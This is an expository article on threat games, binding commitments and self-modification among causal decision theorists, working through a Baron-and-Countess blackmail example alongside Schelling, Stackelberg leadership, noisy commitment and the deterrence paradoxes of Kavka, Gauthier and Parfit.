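# Commitment and self-modification in threat games between causal decision theorists

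## Threats, commitments and causal decision theory

In a threat game, one player can gain by convincing the other that it will harm them both unless the other yields. Blackmail is the clearest example, and strikes, price wars and nuclear deterrence often have the same structure. The threatened player can make the threat pointless by convincing the threatener that it will never yield. Which player does better depends largely on which commits first, and "first" becomes hard to define when the players can foresee each other's choices. Game theorists have worked on such games since the 1950s. Philosophers reached some of the same problems through causal decision theory (CDT), the theory that one should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. An agent that follows CDT is bad at carrying out threats that would harm it, and it often has good reason to modify itself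 to become better at it.

*The Blackmail Equation*, a post on the forum Less Wrong that sets out a model by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a small example. A Baron and a Countess have had an affair. The Countess decides whether to pay the Baron for his silence. He sees her choice and then decides whether to reveal the affair. Each of them loses 100 units of utility if he reveals it, and a payment moves 10 units from her to him. In each cell the Baron's payoff comes first.

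| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron stays silent** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| **Baron reveals** | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |

### Why the bare threat is empty

Suppose the Baron simply announces that he will talk unless she pays. Game theorists test such an announcement by backward induction. They solve the last choice in the game, replace that choice with its result, and then move one step back.

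The Baron chooses last. If the Countess has paid, silence gives him 10 and revealing gives him −90. If she has refused, silence gives him 0 and revealing gives him −100. He therefore stays silent in both cases. The Countess can work this out, so she refuses, which leaves her at 0 rather than −10. He says nothing, and both end with 0. His announcement has made no difference, because she has no good reason to believe it. A threat is credible when the other player has good reason to believe that the threatener will carry it out.

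Nash equilibrium, the older test for a solution, does not detect this fault. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own. A strategy for the Baron covers both being paid and not being paid, so he has four strategies. *The Blackmail Equation* gives the label "blackmail" to the one in which he stays silent if paid and reveals if not. This strategy and the Countess's strategy of paying form a Nash equilibrium, because he cannot improve on 10 and she would fall from −10 to −100 by refusing. They pass the test only because she never refuses, so the test does not check whether he would actually reveal if she did. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, Nash equilibrium is insensitive to what happens off the path of play.

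The economist Reinhard Selten closed the gap in 1965 with a stricter requirement, subgame perfection. A subgame is the part of a game that follows from a given choice point, and a subgame perfect equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players never reach. After a refusal, the subgame consists of one decision by the Baron, and revealing is the worse choice for him, so the blackmail equilibrium is not subgame perfect. In the equilibrium that remains, the Baron keeps quiet whether or not the Countess pays, and she does not pay. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Selten shared, Mäler described the threats that this test removes as empty, since carrying them out is not in the threatener's interest.

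Backward induction has a known difficulty in longer games, where a player may have to predict rational behavior from someone who could have reached that point only by acting irrationally. This does not matter in the blackmail game, because each player moves only once and the Baron has already seen what the Countess did when he makes his choice. The argument does require the Countess to know the Baron's payoffs and expect him to act on them, and a serious blackmailer will try to change those beliefs.

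### Binding oneself

The standard account of how he might do so comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory.

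In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer and a seller both know that a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, so the buyer cannot convincingly claim that $16,000 is the limit. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so $16,000 is now the limit. Once the buyer shows the seller the contract, the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. In another example, two drivers contest the right of way, and one speeds up until stopping is no longer possible. The other driver has to yield once they see this.

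Both the buyer and the driver have made a commitment, a step that fixes what one will do later, regardless of what would otherwise be best at the time. The driver destroyed an option, while the buyer kept the option but attached a penalty to it. Such a penalty must exceed the loss from following through. The Baron loses 100 by revealing after a refusal, so the forfeit for staying silent must be worth more than 100. A contract also binds only as long as nobody can undo it. Schelling pointed out that the seller might look for the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

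The Baron needs a conditional commitment, one that makes his action depend on what the Countess does. If he committed himself to reveal in any case, she would keep her money, since −100 is better than −110, and both would suffer. If he committed himself to silence in any case, he would get nothing. Schelling distinguished an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, from a threat, which fixes a course of reaction. Once the Baron's reaction is fixed and the Countess knows it, she faces a choice between −10 and −100, so she pays. The Baron collects 10 and never has to carry out his threat.

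This is why, among players who make no mistakes, it hardly matters how much the threatened act would hurt the Baron himself. In *The Blackmail Equation*, he adds the burning of his own palace to the threat, and the result is the same as long as he can still commit to it. Schelling and the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) both reject the claim, made earlier by some game theorists, that a plausible threat must hurt the victim more than the threatener. In the table, both players lose exactly 100 from revealing after a refusal, and the committed threat still works.

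The committed Baron may still have to carry out his threat, because the Countess may refuse anyway through confusion or spite. Schelling allowed for errors of this kind. If the Countess refuses with probability *q*, the Baron's expected payoff is 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 10 − 110*q*. This exceeds the 0 he gets without a threat only if *q* is below 1/11, about 9 per cent. A larger self-inflicted loss would lower this threshold.

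Warnings and bluffs resemble commitments but leave the speaker's incentives unchanged. If the Baron enjoyed scandal, telling the Countess that he would talk unless she paid would be what Schelling calls a warning, since it would only inform her of what he was going to want to do anyway. A bluff misinforms her about his incentives. The Baron pretends that exposure would do him little harm, or that he is too vengeful to care, but has no reason to talk if she refuses. A promise, in Schelling's usage, is a commitment made to the other player, who can release the promiser from it, whereas a threat's power depends on the victim having no such right. (Slantchev instead distinguishes them by content, with threats involving costs and promises involving benefits.) The Baron's demand implies a promise of silence after payment, but with these payoffs he already has an incentive to keep it, since talking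 would reduce his payoff from 10 to −90.

Schelling's examples also changed game theory. In the 1950s most theorists used models that left out timing or assumed that players could make binding agreements. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traced the later work of Selten and John Harsanyi on non-cooperative games back to Schelling's book, and noted Selten's 1964 remark that the cooperative approach assumed away the problem of commitment.

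### What causal decision theory holds fixed

Backward induction took for granted that the Baron, once refused, compares revealing with silence and treats the refusal as settled. CDT gives a reason for that. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, the expected utility of an act *A* is

EU(*A*) = Σᵢ P(*A* > *S*ᵢ) × U(*A* & *S*ᵢ)

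Here the *S*ᵢ are the possible states of the world, U(*A* & *S*ᵢ) is the utility of doing *A* in state *S*ᵢ, and P(*A* > *S*ᵢ) is the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do *A*, *S*ᵢ would obtain". The rival theory, evidential decision theory, replaces P(*A* > *S*ᵢ) with the ordinary conditional probability P(*S*ᵢ | *A*), which measures how strongly the act indicates the state. Philosophers have proposed other formulas for CDT, and these agree in ordinary cases.

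The analysis depends on how we read "if the agent were to do *A*". CDT reads it as a causal counterfactual, a supposition that changes an act and its effects and holds fixed everything the act does not cause. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, describes the supposed world as one that closely resembles the actual world up to the time of the event, departs from it just enough for the event to happen, and then develops under the usual laws.

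The Baron may have to choose before checking whether the Countess has paid, so let *p* be his probability that she has. Revealing now cannot cause her to have paid earlier, so causal decision theory uses the same *p* to evaluate both acts. Silence is worth 10*p* to him and revealing is worth 10*p* − 100, so silence is better by 100 whatever the value of *p*.

CDT applies this reasoning even in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box; otherwise the box is empty. A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed. Whatever the probability that the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the agent takes both and will usually find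 the opaque box empty. An evidential decision theorist treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. In Schwarz's textbook, given 95 per cent confidence in the predictor, the evidential expected utility is 950,000 for taking one box and 51,000 for taking both. Philosophers have debated the case for more than fifty years without reaching agreement.

A Countess who reads people well puts the Baron in a similar position. She pays if she foresees that he would talk after a refusal, and otherwise she keeps her money. Barons who would talk therefore get paid. Yet a CDT Baron who meets with a refusal holds it fixed, along with the prediction behind it, and keeps quiet, which is just what she foresaw. (Some theorists would have him reason with a logical counterfactual instead, and suppose that his decision procedure gives a different output, in which case her prediction changes too.)

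The verdict changes if the agent can commit to taking one box before the predictor makes its prediction. The commitment would then be one of the causes of the prediction, and a CDT agent would take that into account. Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit itself at that point should do so. By committing, Schwarz means that the later self becomes an automaton that executes the plan and no longer decides anything. CDT can therefore approve of binding oneself to an act that it would condemn if the agent were still free to choose.

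### Self-modification, commitment and act

An agent in a threat game may thus have up to three kinds of step to evaluate. The act is what the agent does when the moment arrives. The Baron talks or keeps quiet, and the Countess pays or refuses. A commitment comes before the act and fixes it, usually for one matter only, as the house buyer's bet did. In self-modification, an agent changes its own decision procedure, values or dispositions, which may commit it on many matters at once. The Baron could make himself so vengeful that punishing a refusal was worth more than 100 to him. He would then carry out this threat and many others without signing a contract for any of them. The Countess could likewise turn herself into someone who never pays any blackmailer.

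These steps interact, so an agent evaluating one must make assumptions about the others. An agent treats step X as prior to step Y if it lets Y vary in response to X when evaluating X, and holds X fixed when evaluating Y. The two steps may belong to different players. When the Baron compares possible commitments, he lets the Countess's act vary with them, so that she would pay under some and refuse under others. If she takes his commitment as given when she decides whether to pay, both of them treat his commitment as prior to her act, and the blackmail succeeds.

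The relation describes how agents reason, and it need not match the order in which they act. The Baron talks or stays silent after the Countess decides, but she reacts to his plan for that later moment. In *The Blackmail Equation*, blackmail requires the Countess to accept this plan as a fixed fact. The post also extends the model to agents that have read each other's source code. Commenters disagreed about what coming first would mean. One wrote that whoever precommits first wins. Another replied that there is no "first" in precommitting, because an agent's code already settles what it will do.

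It is natural for a CDT agent to follow the causal order, in which a change to itself shapes its later commitments and those shape its acts. But the Countess can reason about herself in the same way, and the payoff table doesn't determine whether she should give up her resolve never to pay or he should give up his threat. Each of them has to decide whether to hold a self-modification, a commitment or an act fixed while evaluating the other two.

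## How the order of commitments changes the outcome

Suppose the Baron and the Countess can each make one binding commitment before she decides whether to pay. The Baron can commit to revealing the affair unless she pays, and the Countess can commit to refusing to pay, whatever he threatens. The payoffs are the same as before. The result then depends on who commits and on what the other player knows at the time.

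| Who commits | What the other knows | What happens | Baron, Countess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing to know | She refuses, he stays silent | 0, 0 |
| The Baron first | She learns of his threat before she can bind herself | She pays, he stays silent | 10, −10 |
| The Countess first | He learns of her refusal before he can bind himself | He makes no threat, she keeps her money | 0, 0 |
| Both | Neither learns of the other's commitment in time | She refuses, he reveals | −100, −100 |

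If the Countess has already seen the Baron's commitment, she could still commit to refusing, but that would only guarantee her a loss of 100 instead of 10. If she commits first and he sees it, he makes no threat, because it would oblige him to reveal the affair and lose 100. If each commits without knowing about the other's commitment, both commitments take effect.

The Countess's commitment gets her only what she would have had if nobody could commit. It is worth 10 to her because it stops the Baron from taking 10.

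### A game of commitments

The choice of commitments is itself a game. The Baron chooses whether to threaten. The Countess chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives an act for every observation she might make. Her two options are "refuse", under which she never pays, and "yield", under which she pays only if she faces a committed threat. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice, but the Countess learns of any threat before she has to pay.

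| | Countess yields | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron threatens** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |
| **Baron does not threaten** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This game has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, that is, without randomizing. In one, the Baron threatens and the Countess yields. In the other, she refuses and he makes no threat. (She could also deter him by refusing with a set probability.)

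In the peaceful equilibrium, the Countess's policy of refusing is weakly dominated, meaning that it is never better than yielding and is sometimes worse. If the Baron makes no threat, she gets 0 under either policy. If he does threaten, yielding gives her −10 and refusing gives her −100. If she assigns even a small probability *ε* to a threat, she therefore expects to do 90*ε* worse by refusing than by yielding. Theorists often discard equilibria that rest on weakly dominated strategies, and here that leaves only the one in which she yields to a threat.

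That comparison holds the Baron's choice fixed while hers varies, which makes sense only if he cannot see her policy before he chooses. If he can see it, refusing leads him to make no threat and gives her 0, while yielding leads him to threaten and gives her −10. Refusing is now better by 10, although the payoffs in the table are the same. She treats her commitment as coming before his because his depends on hers. Both verdicts follow from causal decision theory, since her policy can affect his choice only if he can see it.

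The Baron's commitment also works only if the Countess can see it. If she must decide whether to pay without learning whether he has committed, his commitment cannot affect her decision. It makes no difference to him if she pays and leaves him 100 worse off if she refuses, so committing to the threat is now the weakly dominated choice.

### Chicken and Stackelberg leadership

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each would most like to drive on while the other swerves. Both swerving is next best, then swerving alone, and a crash is worst. In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives on. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo writes in the forum post *The Commitment Races problem* that the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

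Blackmail resembles Chicken, except that the Countess lacks an incentive the drivers have. A driver who expects the other to swerve gains by driving on, but the Countess gains nothing by committing to refuse if no threat is coming. Neither strategy in Chicken is weakly dominated, so there is no reason within the game to expect a particular driver to win. The game of commitments, however, favors the Baron unless he can see in advance that the Countess will refuse. The drivers also need only an unconditional commitment, while the Baron's has to depend on what she does.

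Economists had a model of the advantage of going first well before Schelling. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg argued that a firm with one competitor gains if it can commit to a production quantity (recounted in Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024, *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*). *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) reports an experiment on a simple market of this kind. Each unit costs 6 to make and sells for 30 minus the two firms' total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 8 units and earns 64, which economists call the Cournot equilibrium.

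Now let one firm commit to a quantity *q* while the other watches. The follower's best reply is 12 − *q*/2, so the leader earns

(24 − *q* − (12 − *q*/2)) × *q* = (12 − *q*/2) × *q*

The leader's profit is highest at *q* = 12. The follower then produces 6, and the profits are 72 for the leader and 36 for the follower. The leader must be bound to produce 12, because once the follower has settled on 6, the leader would rather produce 9 and earn 81. A follower who expected this would produce more than 6.

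von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved a more general result. A leader who can commit to any strategy, including a randomized one, does at least as well as in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. But leading may still be worse than following. When firms with similar products compete on price, as van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous price leadership*, explain, each earns more by leading than by moving at the same time as its rival, and if their costs are close it earns more still by following, because the follower can undercut the leader's price.

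### What it takes to be first

Suppose the Baron signs his commitment on Monday and posts a letter about it. The Countess signs hers on Tuesday, and the letter arrives on Wednesday. He committed first, but both lose 100, just as they would if he had signed a day after her without knowing what she had done. A player benefits from being first only if the other side learns of the commitment while it can still respond. Kokotajlo likewise warns that "first" need not refer to clock time, since what matters is which commitments an agent knows about when it chooses.

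Whether a player should commit depends on how likely the commitment is to come in time to influence the other player. Suppose the Countess thinks that news of her refusal will reach the Baron in time with probability *r*, and that otherwise he will already have committed himself. A policy of yielding loses her 10 either way, while a policy of refusing has an expected payoff of −100(1 − *r*), so refusing is better only if *r* is above 0.9. The Baron should threaten only if the probability that she has already bound herself is below 1/11, the same limit as for a mistaken refusal. Each can judge that their own condition is met while being wrong about the other, and then both commitments go through.

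The other side must also learn enough about what the commitment says. If the Countess hears that the Baron has bound himself to talk, but not that payment would release him, she will keep her money, just as she would if he had bound himself to talk whether or not she paid. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) analyzed games in which an attacker can observe some aspects of a defender's actions but not others.

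### When the report is slightly unreliable

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in the follower's information eliminates the leader's first-mover advantage, rather than slightly reducing it as one might expect.

His own example shows why. Turocy (2016) recomputed it in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. S stands for the Stackelberg move and C for the Cournot move, and the leader's payoff comes first.

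| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower always does best by matching the leader's move. If they move simultaneously, the leader plays C, which gives it 1 more than S whatever the follower does, so the follower also plays C and both get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

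Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is correct 99 per cent of the time. No pure equilibrium then preserves the leader's advantage. A follower who is certain that the leader will play S will treat a report of C as an error and play S anyway. But if the follower plays S regardless of the report, the leader can switch to C and get 6. In the only pure equilibrium, both play C and the follower ignores the report. The same would be true if the report were correct 99.99 per cent of the time.

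van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that this conclusion depends on excluding randomized strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. If the report is wrong with probability *ε*, the leader plays S with probability 1 − *ε*. The follower plays S after a report of S, and after a report of C plays S with probability

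(1 − 4*ε*) / (2 − 4*ε*)

With a 1 per cent error rate, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time, and the follower answers a report of C with S about 49 per cent of the time. Because the leader occasionally plays C, the follower has a reason to read the report. A report of C is as likely to be mistaken (0.99 × 0.01) as correct (0.01 × 0.99), so the follower is indifferent between the two replies and willing to randomize. The leader earns about 4.99, nearly the full 5. Turocy computed that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is right at least three-quarters of the time. In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1 per cent of the time and earns about 4.01.

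Theorists have disagreed about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens offered a selection theory that favors the one near the Stackelberg outcome. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, Schlag and Oechssler (2001) tried a wide range of learning and evolutionary processes and found that almost all of them allow the outcome without a first-mover advantage. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader's move, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the move were invisible. This is because a follower who is sure what the leader did will not pay to check, and a leader who expects no check has no reason to stick to a move that is worthwhile only if the follower sees it.

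Human players mostly behave as van Damme and Hurkens predict. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a game very like Bagwell's for money, with a new opponent in every round. With 1 per cent noise, the number of leaders playing S rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise it rose from 7 to 14, and in a longer session it settled at 9 out of 11. The followers mostly treated the report as accurate, playing C after a report of S in only 16 of 212 cases, and the leaders learned to rely on this. Neither theory describes followers as reasoning this way. *The Fragility of Commitment* likewise finds that commitment regains its value once the model allows for players who are less than fully rational.

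Strictly, Bagwell's argument does not show that noise would protect the Countess in the blackmail game, because a tie in the Baron's payoffs keeps her response from mattering in the way the argument requires. If she is certain of his threat and pays regardless of the report, he gets 10 whether or not he has committed, so he has no reason to change his plan. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) flag this kind of sensitivity in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, and their own results on small noise depend on the payoffs having no special coincidences.

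Charging the Baron 1 unit for committing removes the tie. If the Countess is going to pay anyway, he now prefers not to commit. A Countess who foresees this will refuse, so blackmail disappears from the pure equilibria. It returns in a mixed one. If the report of his choice is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the Baron commits 11 times out of 12. The Countess always pays when she receives a report that he has committed, and pays about 89 per cent of the time when she receives a report that he has not. Noise helps her very little in this equilibrium, where he earns about 8.9, compared with 9 if she could see his commitment perfectly.

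### Choosing when to move

So far the order of moves has been set outside the game. Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) let the players choose it, and their two models give opposite results.

In the first model, each firm announces whether it will produce in period 1 or period 2, and both then choose quantities in the announced order. As Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005) explain in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, producing early in the market described above is better whatever the rival does. It raises a firm's profit from 64 to 72 if the rival produces late, and from 36 to 64 if the rival produces early. Both firms therefore choose period 1, neither leads, and each earns 64. Wanting to lead does not hurt the firms here because, before choosing quantities, both know that they will move at the same time.

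In Hamilton and Slutsky's other model, a firm can move early only by committing to a quantity, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. A firm that waits sees what its rival did in period 1. If each firm either commits to the leader's quantity of 12 or waits, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Firm 2 commits | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 commits** | 0, 0 | 72, 36 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 36, 72 | 64, 64 |

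This is a game of Chicken. Each firm wants to lead, but if both try, the price falls to the cost of production and neither earns anything, an outcome economists call Stackelberg warfare. The game has two equilibria with a single leader and a symmetric one in which each firm commits with probability 2/11. In the symmetric one, each firm expects to earn about 58.9, less than the 64 it would earn if neither could commit early.

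Schelling noticed that the fear of a clash might keep a player from committing at all. In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, van Damme and Hurkens (1996) used this idea to predict which firm will lead when one has lower costs. They applied risk dominance, which selects the less risky of two equilibria. In a two-by-two game, one multiplies the losses that the two players would suffer by deviating from each equilibrium and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. The low-cost firm gains more from leading and loses less in a clash, so it becomes the leader. They confirmed this in the full game, where firms can choose any quantity, because the two-by-two calculation can give the wrong answer. In the blackmail game of commitments, that calculation favors the Baron, since the product is 10 × 90 = 900 for the equilibrium in which the Countess pays and 100 × 0 = 0 for the one in which she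 refuses.

Laboratory evidence on leading is less encouraging. When Huck, Müller and Normann let students choose among three quantities and two periods, only 10 of 200 markets ended with a leader and a follower who played its best reply, while 90 ended at the Cournot quantities. Twenty-seven firms led with a quantity of 12, and 17 of them met a follower who produced more than its best reply. The mildest such punishment reduced the follower's payoff by 4 and the leader's by 24. Firms that led with 12 earned about 52 on average, and those that waited earned about 63. Huck and colleagues suggest that the players disliked unequal outcomes. That may also explain why leaders did much better in the experiment with noisy reports, where the roles were assigned and no outcome gave the two players equal payoffs.

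Another explanation does not rely on a dislike of inequality. Matsumura, Murooka and Ogawa (2009), in *Randomized Strategy Equilibrium and Simultaneous-Move Outcome in the Action Commitment Game*, added a small cost of moving early. They found a mixed equilibrium in which firms choose quantities to suit the uncertainty. As the cost shrinks to zero, this equilibrium approaches the Cournot outcome.

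Letting the players choose when to commit can reverse the advantage in blackmail. Suppose they have two days to make commitments, each learns overnight what the other has done, and the Countess must pay or refuse on the third day. If nobody has committed by the second day, they face the game of commitments described earlier. She has no reason to choose refusal, which is weakly dominated, so the blackmailer threatens and she pays.

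On the first day, the Countess expects to lose 10 if both of them wait. She can avoid this loss by committing at once to refuse, since a Baron who has waited will see her commitment and make no threat. The Baron gains nothing from an early threat. If she waits, he gets 10 whether he threatens on the first day or the second. If she commits to refuse, he loses 100 by threatening early and nothing by waiting. Threatening early is now weakly dominated, and if he rules it out, she keeps her money. There is still an equilibrium in which he threatens on the first day and she waits and pays, but it requires him to take a risk for no gain. Adding an earlier day on which only the Baron could commit would give him the advantage again.

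## Whether a useful disposition makes the threatened act rational

Someone who commits to a threat by changing his character still has to decide whether to carry it out, unlike a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel. Suppose the Baron has openly made himself the kind of man who carries out his threats. He had good reason to, since it would very probably gain him 10. The Countess refuses anyway, and revealing the affair would now leave him 100 worse off and bring him nothing. Since the 1970s, philosophers have disagreed about whether his good reasons for acquiring the disposition are also reasons to act on it.

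### Kavka's paradox

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, put the problem in moral terms. A nation believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent a rival from attacking it. It expects the threat to work if it really intends to retaliate, but fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. It also recognizes that retaliating after an attack would kill many millions of innocent people. Kavka called this a Special Deterrent Situation. A defender is in one if the defender reasonably and correctly believes four things:

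- Preventing an extremely harmful and unjust offense probably requires a conditional intention to inflict a harmful sanction on innocent people.
- The intention would very likely deter the offense.
- The offense and the sanction would both do very great harm, in roughly equal amounts, or the sanction would do less.
- If the offense took place, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction.

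Kavka added one moral premise, that an agent should maximize expected utility when a very great deal of utility is at stake. He narrowed it so that people who reject utilitarianism could accept it. It applies only when the stakes are harms, when people would otherwise probably suffer serious injustice, and when the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

By the fourth condition, retaliating would be wrong. But forming the intention to retaliate will probably prevent a catastrophe and probably never lead to retaliation, so by the moral premise it is right to form it. It can therefore be right to intend what one knows it would be wrong to do. Kavka explained this by pointing out that most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention affects what someone else does and, if it succeeds, prevents the occasion for the act from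 arising.

Kavka then argued that a rational and good defender cannot form the intention to retaliate. Someone who does not treat conclusive moral reasons as conclusive is not good, and someone who does but is still disposed to retaliate is not rational. A good defender can solemnly pledge to retaliate, but that is only an attempt to form the intention. A vengeful defender could form it without difficulty. Kavka concluded that a good defender ought to try to become corrupt, perhaps through a program of re-education, and that a defender who is already vengeful ought not to reform. A good defender can attempt self-corruption while also bluffing, even if bluffing looks easier.

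Kavka attributes the problem to an intention's place between two acts. An intention completes the act of forming it and begins the intended act. The defender has excellent reasons to form the intention but conclusive reasons not to carry it out.

Pruss (2025) returns to the moral question in *Nuclear deterrence, part I*. He assumes that all-out retaliation is wrong, and asks whether a leader may acquire a disposition to retaliate when it is morally certain that the disposition will deter the enemy. He used to think not, because nobody should become disposed to do wrong, but a counterexample changed his mind. In it, someone trapped in a maze full of lethal dangers can survive only by blindly obeying an expert's instructions over headphones. Someone who obeys this way would shoot an innocent bystander if the expert said to. But it is morally certain that the expert is benevolent and will never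 give that instruction, so acquiring the disposition seems permissible.

The maze differs from deterrence in that obeying the expert is normally harmless. Pruss replied that the contrast is weaker than it looks because all-out retaliation could also be permissible in unusual circumstances, for example if the few surviving missiles were aimed only at legitimate military targets. He is less confident when the expert's benevolence is uncertain, and would not be sure that blind obedience was permissible if there were a 10 per cent chance that the expert was not so benevolent. Kavka's second condition requires only that deterrence be very likely, so Pruss's argument supports a narrower class of threats than Kavka's. Both Kavka and Pruss evaluate the disposition by its probable effects, and neither concludes that those effects make retaliation right.

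### Gauthier on promises and threats

In the 1980s David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent policy, it is rational to carry out the threat when deterrence fails, a conclusion Kavka had avoided. He later withdrew this claim for most threats but kept a similar view of promises. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, explains the difference with stories about farmers.

One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week later. Both would do better if they helped each other harvest. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the neighbor's help once he has had it. The neighbor will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will return the help, and he is good at detecting insincerity. If the farmer always chooses the act with the best future consequences, he knows that he will not return the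 help, so he cannot sincerely say that he will, and he harvests alone.

Gauthier's solution was to evaluate ways of deliberating before evaluating acts. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, and its benefits include the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it. On this view, the farmer should return the help, even though breaking his word would by that point be better for him.

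Gauthier applied this to Kavka's toxin puzzle. A donor will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. The donor is very good at discerning intentions, but the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink. Kavka thought that drinking could not be rational, since by morning it would bring only illness. Gauthier disagreed. He argued that it would be sensible to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to pour the toxin into your mouth, if nothing else would convince the donor. Making up your mind to drink, he reasoned, earns the same million without the unpleasant night. A causal decision theorist can answer that someone who has only made up their mind still has a choice in the morning, whereas someone strapped to the couch does not.

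Gauthier did not think that one should keep foolish commitments. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting an important job interview, may break the promise. But a buyer who offers $100 for something worth that much to him should pay, even if he learns that the seller would have taken $50. Under the test in *Assure and Threaten*, an agent should keep a commitment if doing so leaves him at least as well off as he would have been had he never made one. Otherwise he should choose the best act still available. The farmer passes this test because harvesting together and returning the help is better for him than harvesting alone.

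Threats normally fail this test, because carrying one out leaves the threatener worse off than if they had never made it. Suppose that two farmers maintain a lane together. The first plans to stop, knowing that the second needs the lane enough to maintain it alone, and the second threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If the first stops anyway, carrying out the threat will leave the second without a usable lane. Without the threat, the second would have maintained the lane alone, which is the better outcome. Promises differ because they have already worked by the time they must be kept, whereas a threat has to be carried out only if it has failed.

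The Baron is in the same position after a refusal. Revealing the affair gives him −100, and he would have had 0 without the threat. A Baron who deliberates in Gauthier's way will keep quiet, and because he knows this beforehand, he cannot sincerely make the threat. The test also undermines the Countess's resolve never to pay. If a committed Baron threatens her anyway, refusing gives her −100, whereas without the resolve she would have paid and lost 10.

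Gauthier saw that the test was also too strict for promises that involve risk. Suppose cooperating will leave the farmer with 8 if he is lucky (probability 0.8) and with 0 if he is not, while harvesting alone would give him 5. Cooperation has an expected value of 6.4, so he wants to promise his help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than never having made it, so the most he can promise is to help if he is lucky. That promise is worth 8 to the neighbor, who declines because he can get 9 without cooperating.

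Gauthier tried to fix this by applying the test to whole policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut prices, and a particular act of retaliation can be rational if the firm is still better off than it would have been without the policy. Suppose the Baron blackmails many people and collects 10 from each one who pays. Carrying out a failed threat now passes the test if the policy brings him at least ten payments for every refusal, which is the same limit of one refusal in eleven that applied to a single threat. No policy could justify what Gauthier called an apocalyptic threat, one where the threatener would lose more by carrying it out than the whole policy could gain. He accepted that a person might need such a threat to escape a serious misfortune but be unable to make it because they are rational, which is a smaller version of the problem he had set out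 to remove.

### Parfit's island

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) defended the view that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, which is the position Gauthier wanted to avoid. Parfit finished the paper in 1994 and directed it at Gauthier's earlier work, but one of his cases also counts against the test for policies.

Two people live on a desert island, and each can see how the other is disposed to act. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out threats, and tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The other escapes by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats. As long as the fulfiller sees this, further threats are pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, the fulfiller threatens to blow them both up unless the ignorer hands over a coconut. It was rational to become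 a threat-ignorer, but Parfit argued that it would be irrational to keep the coconut.

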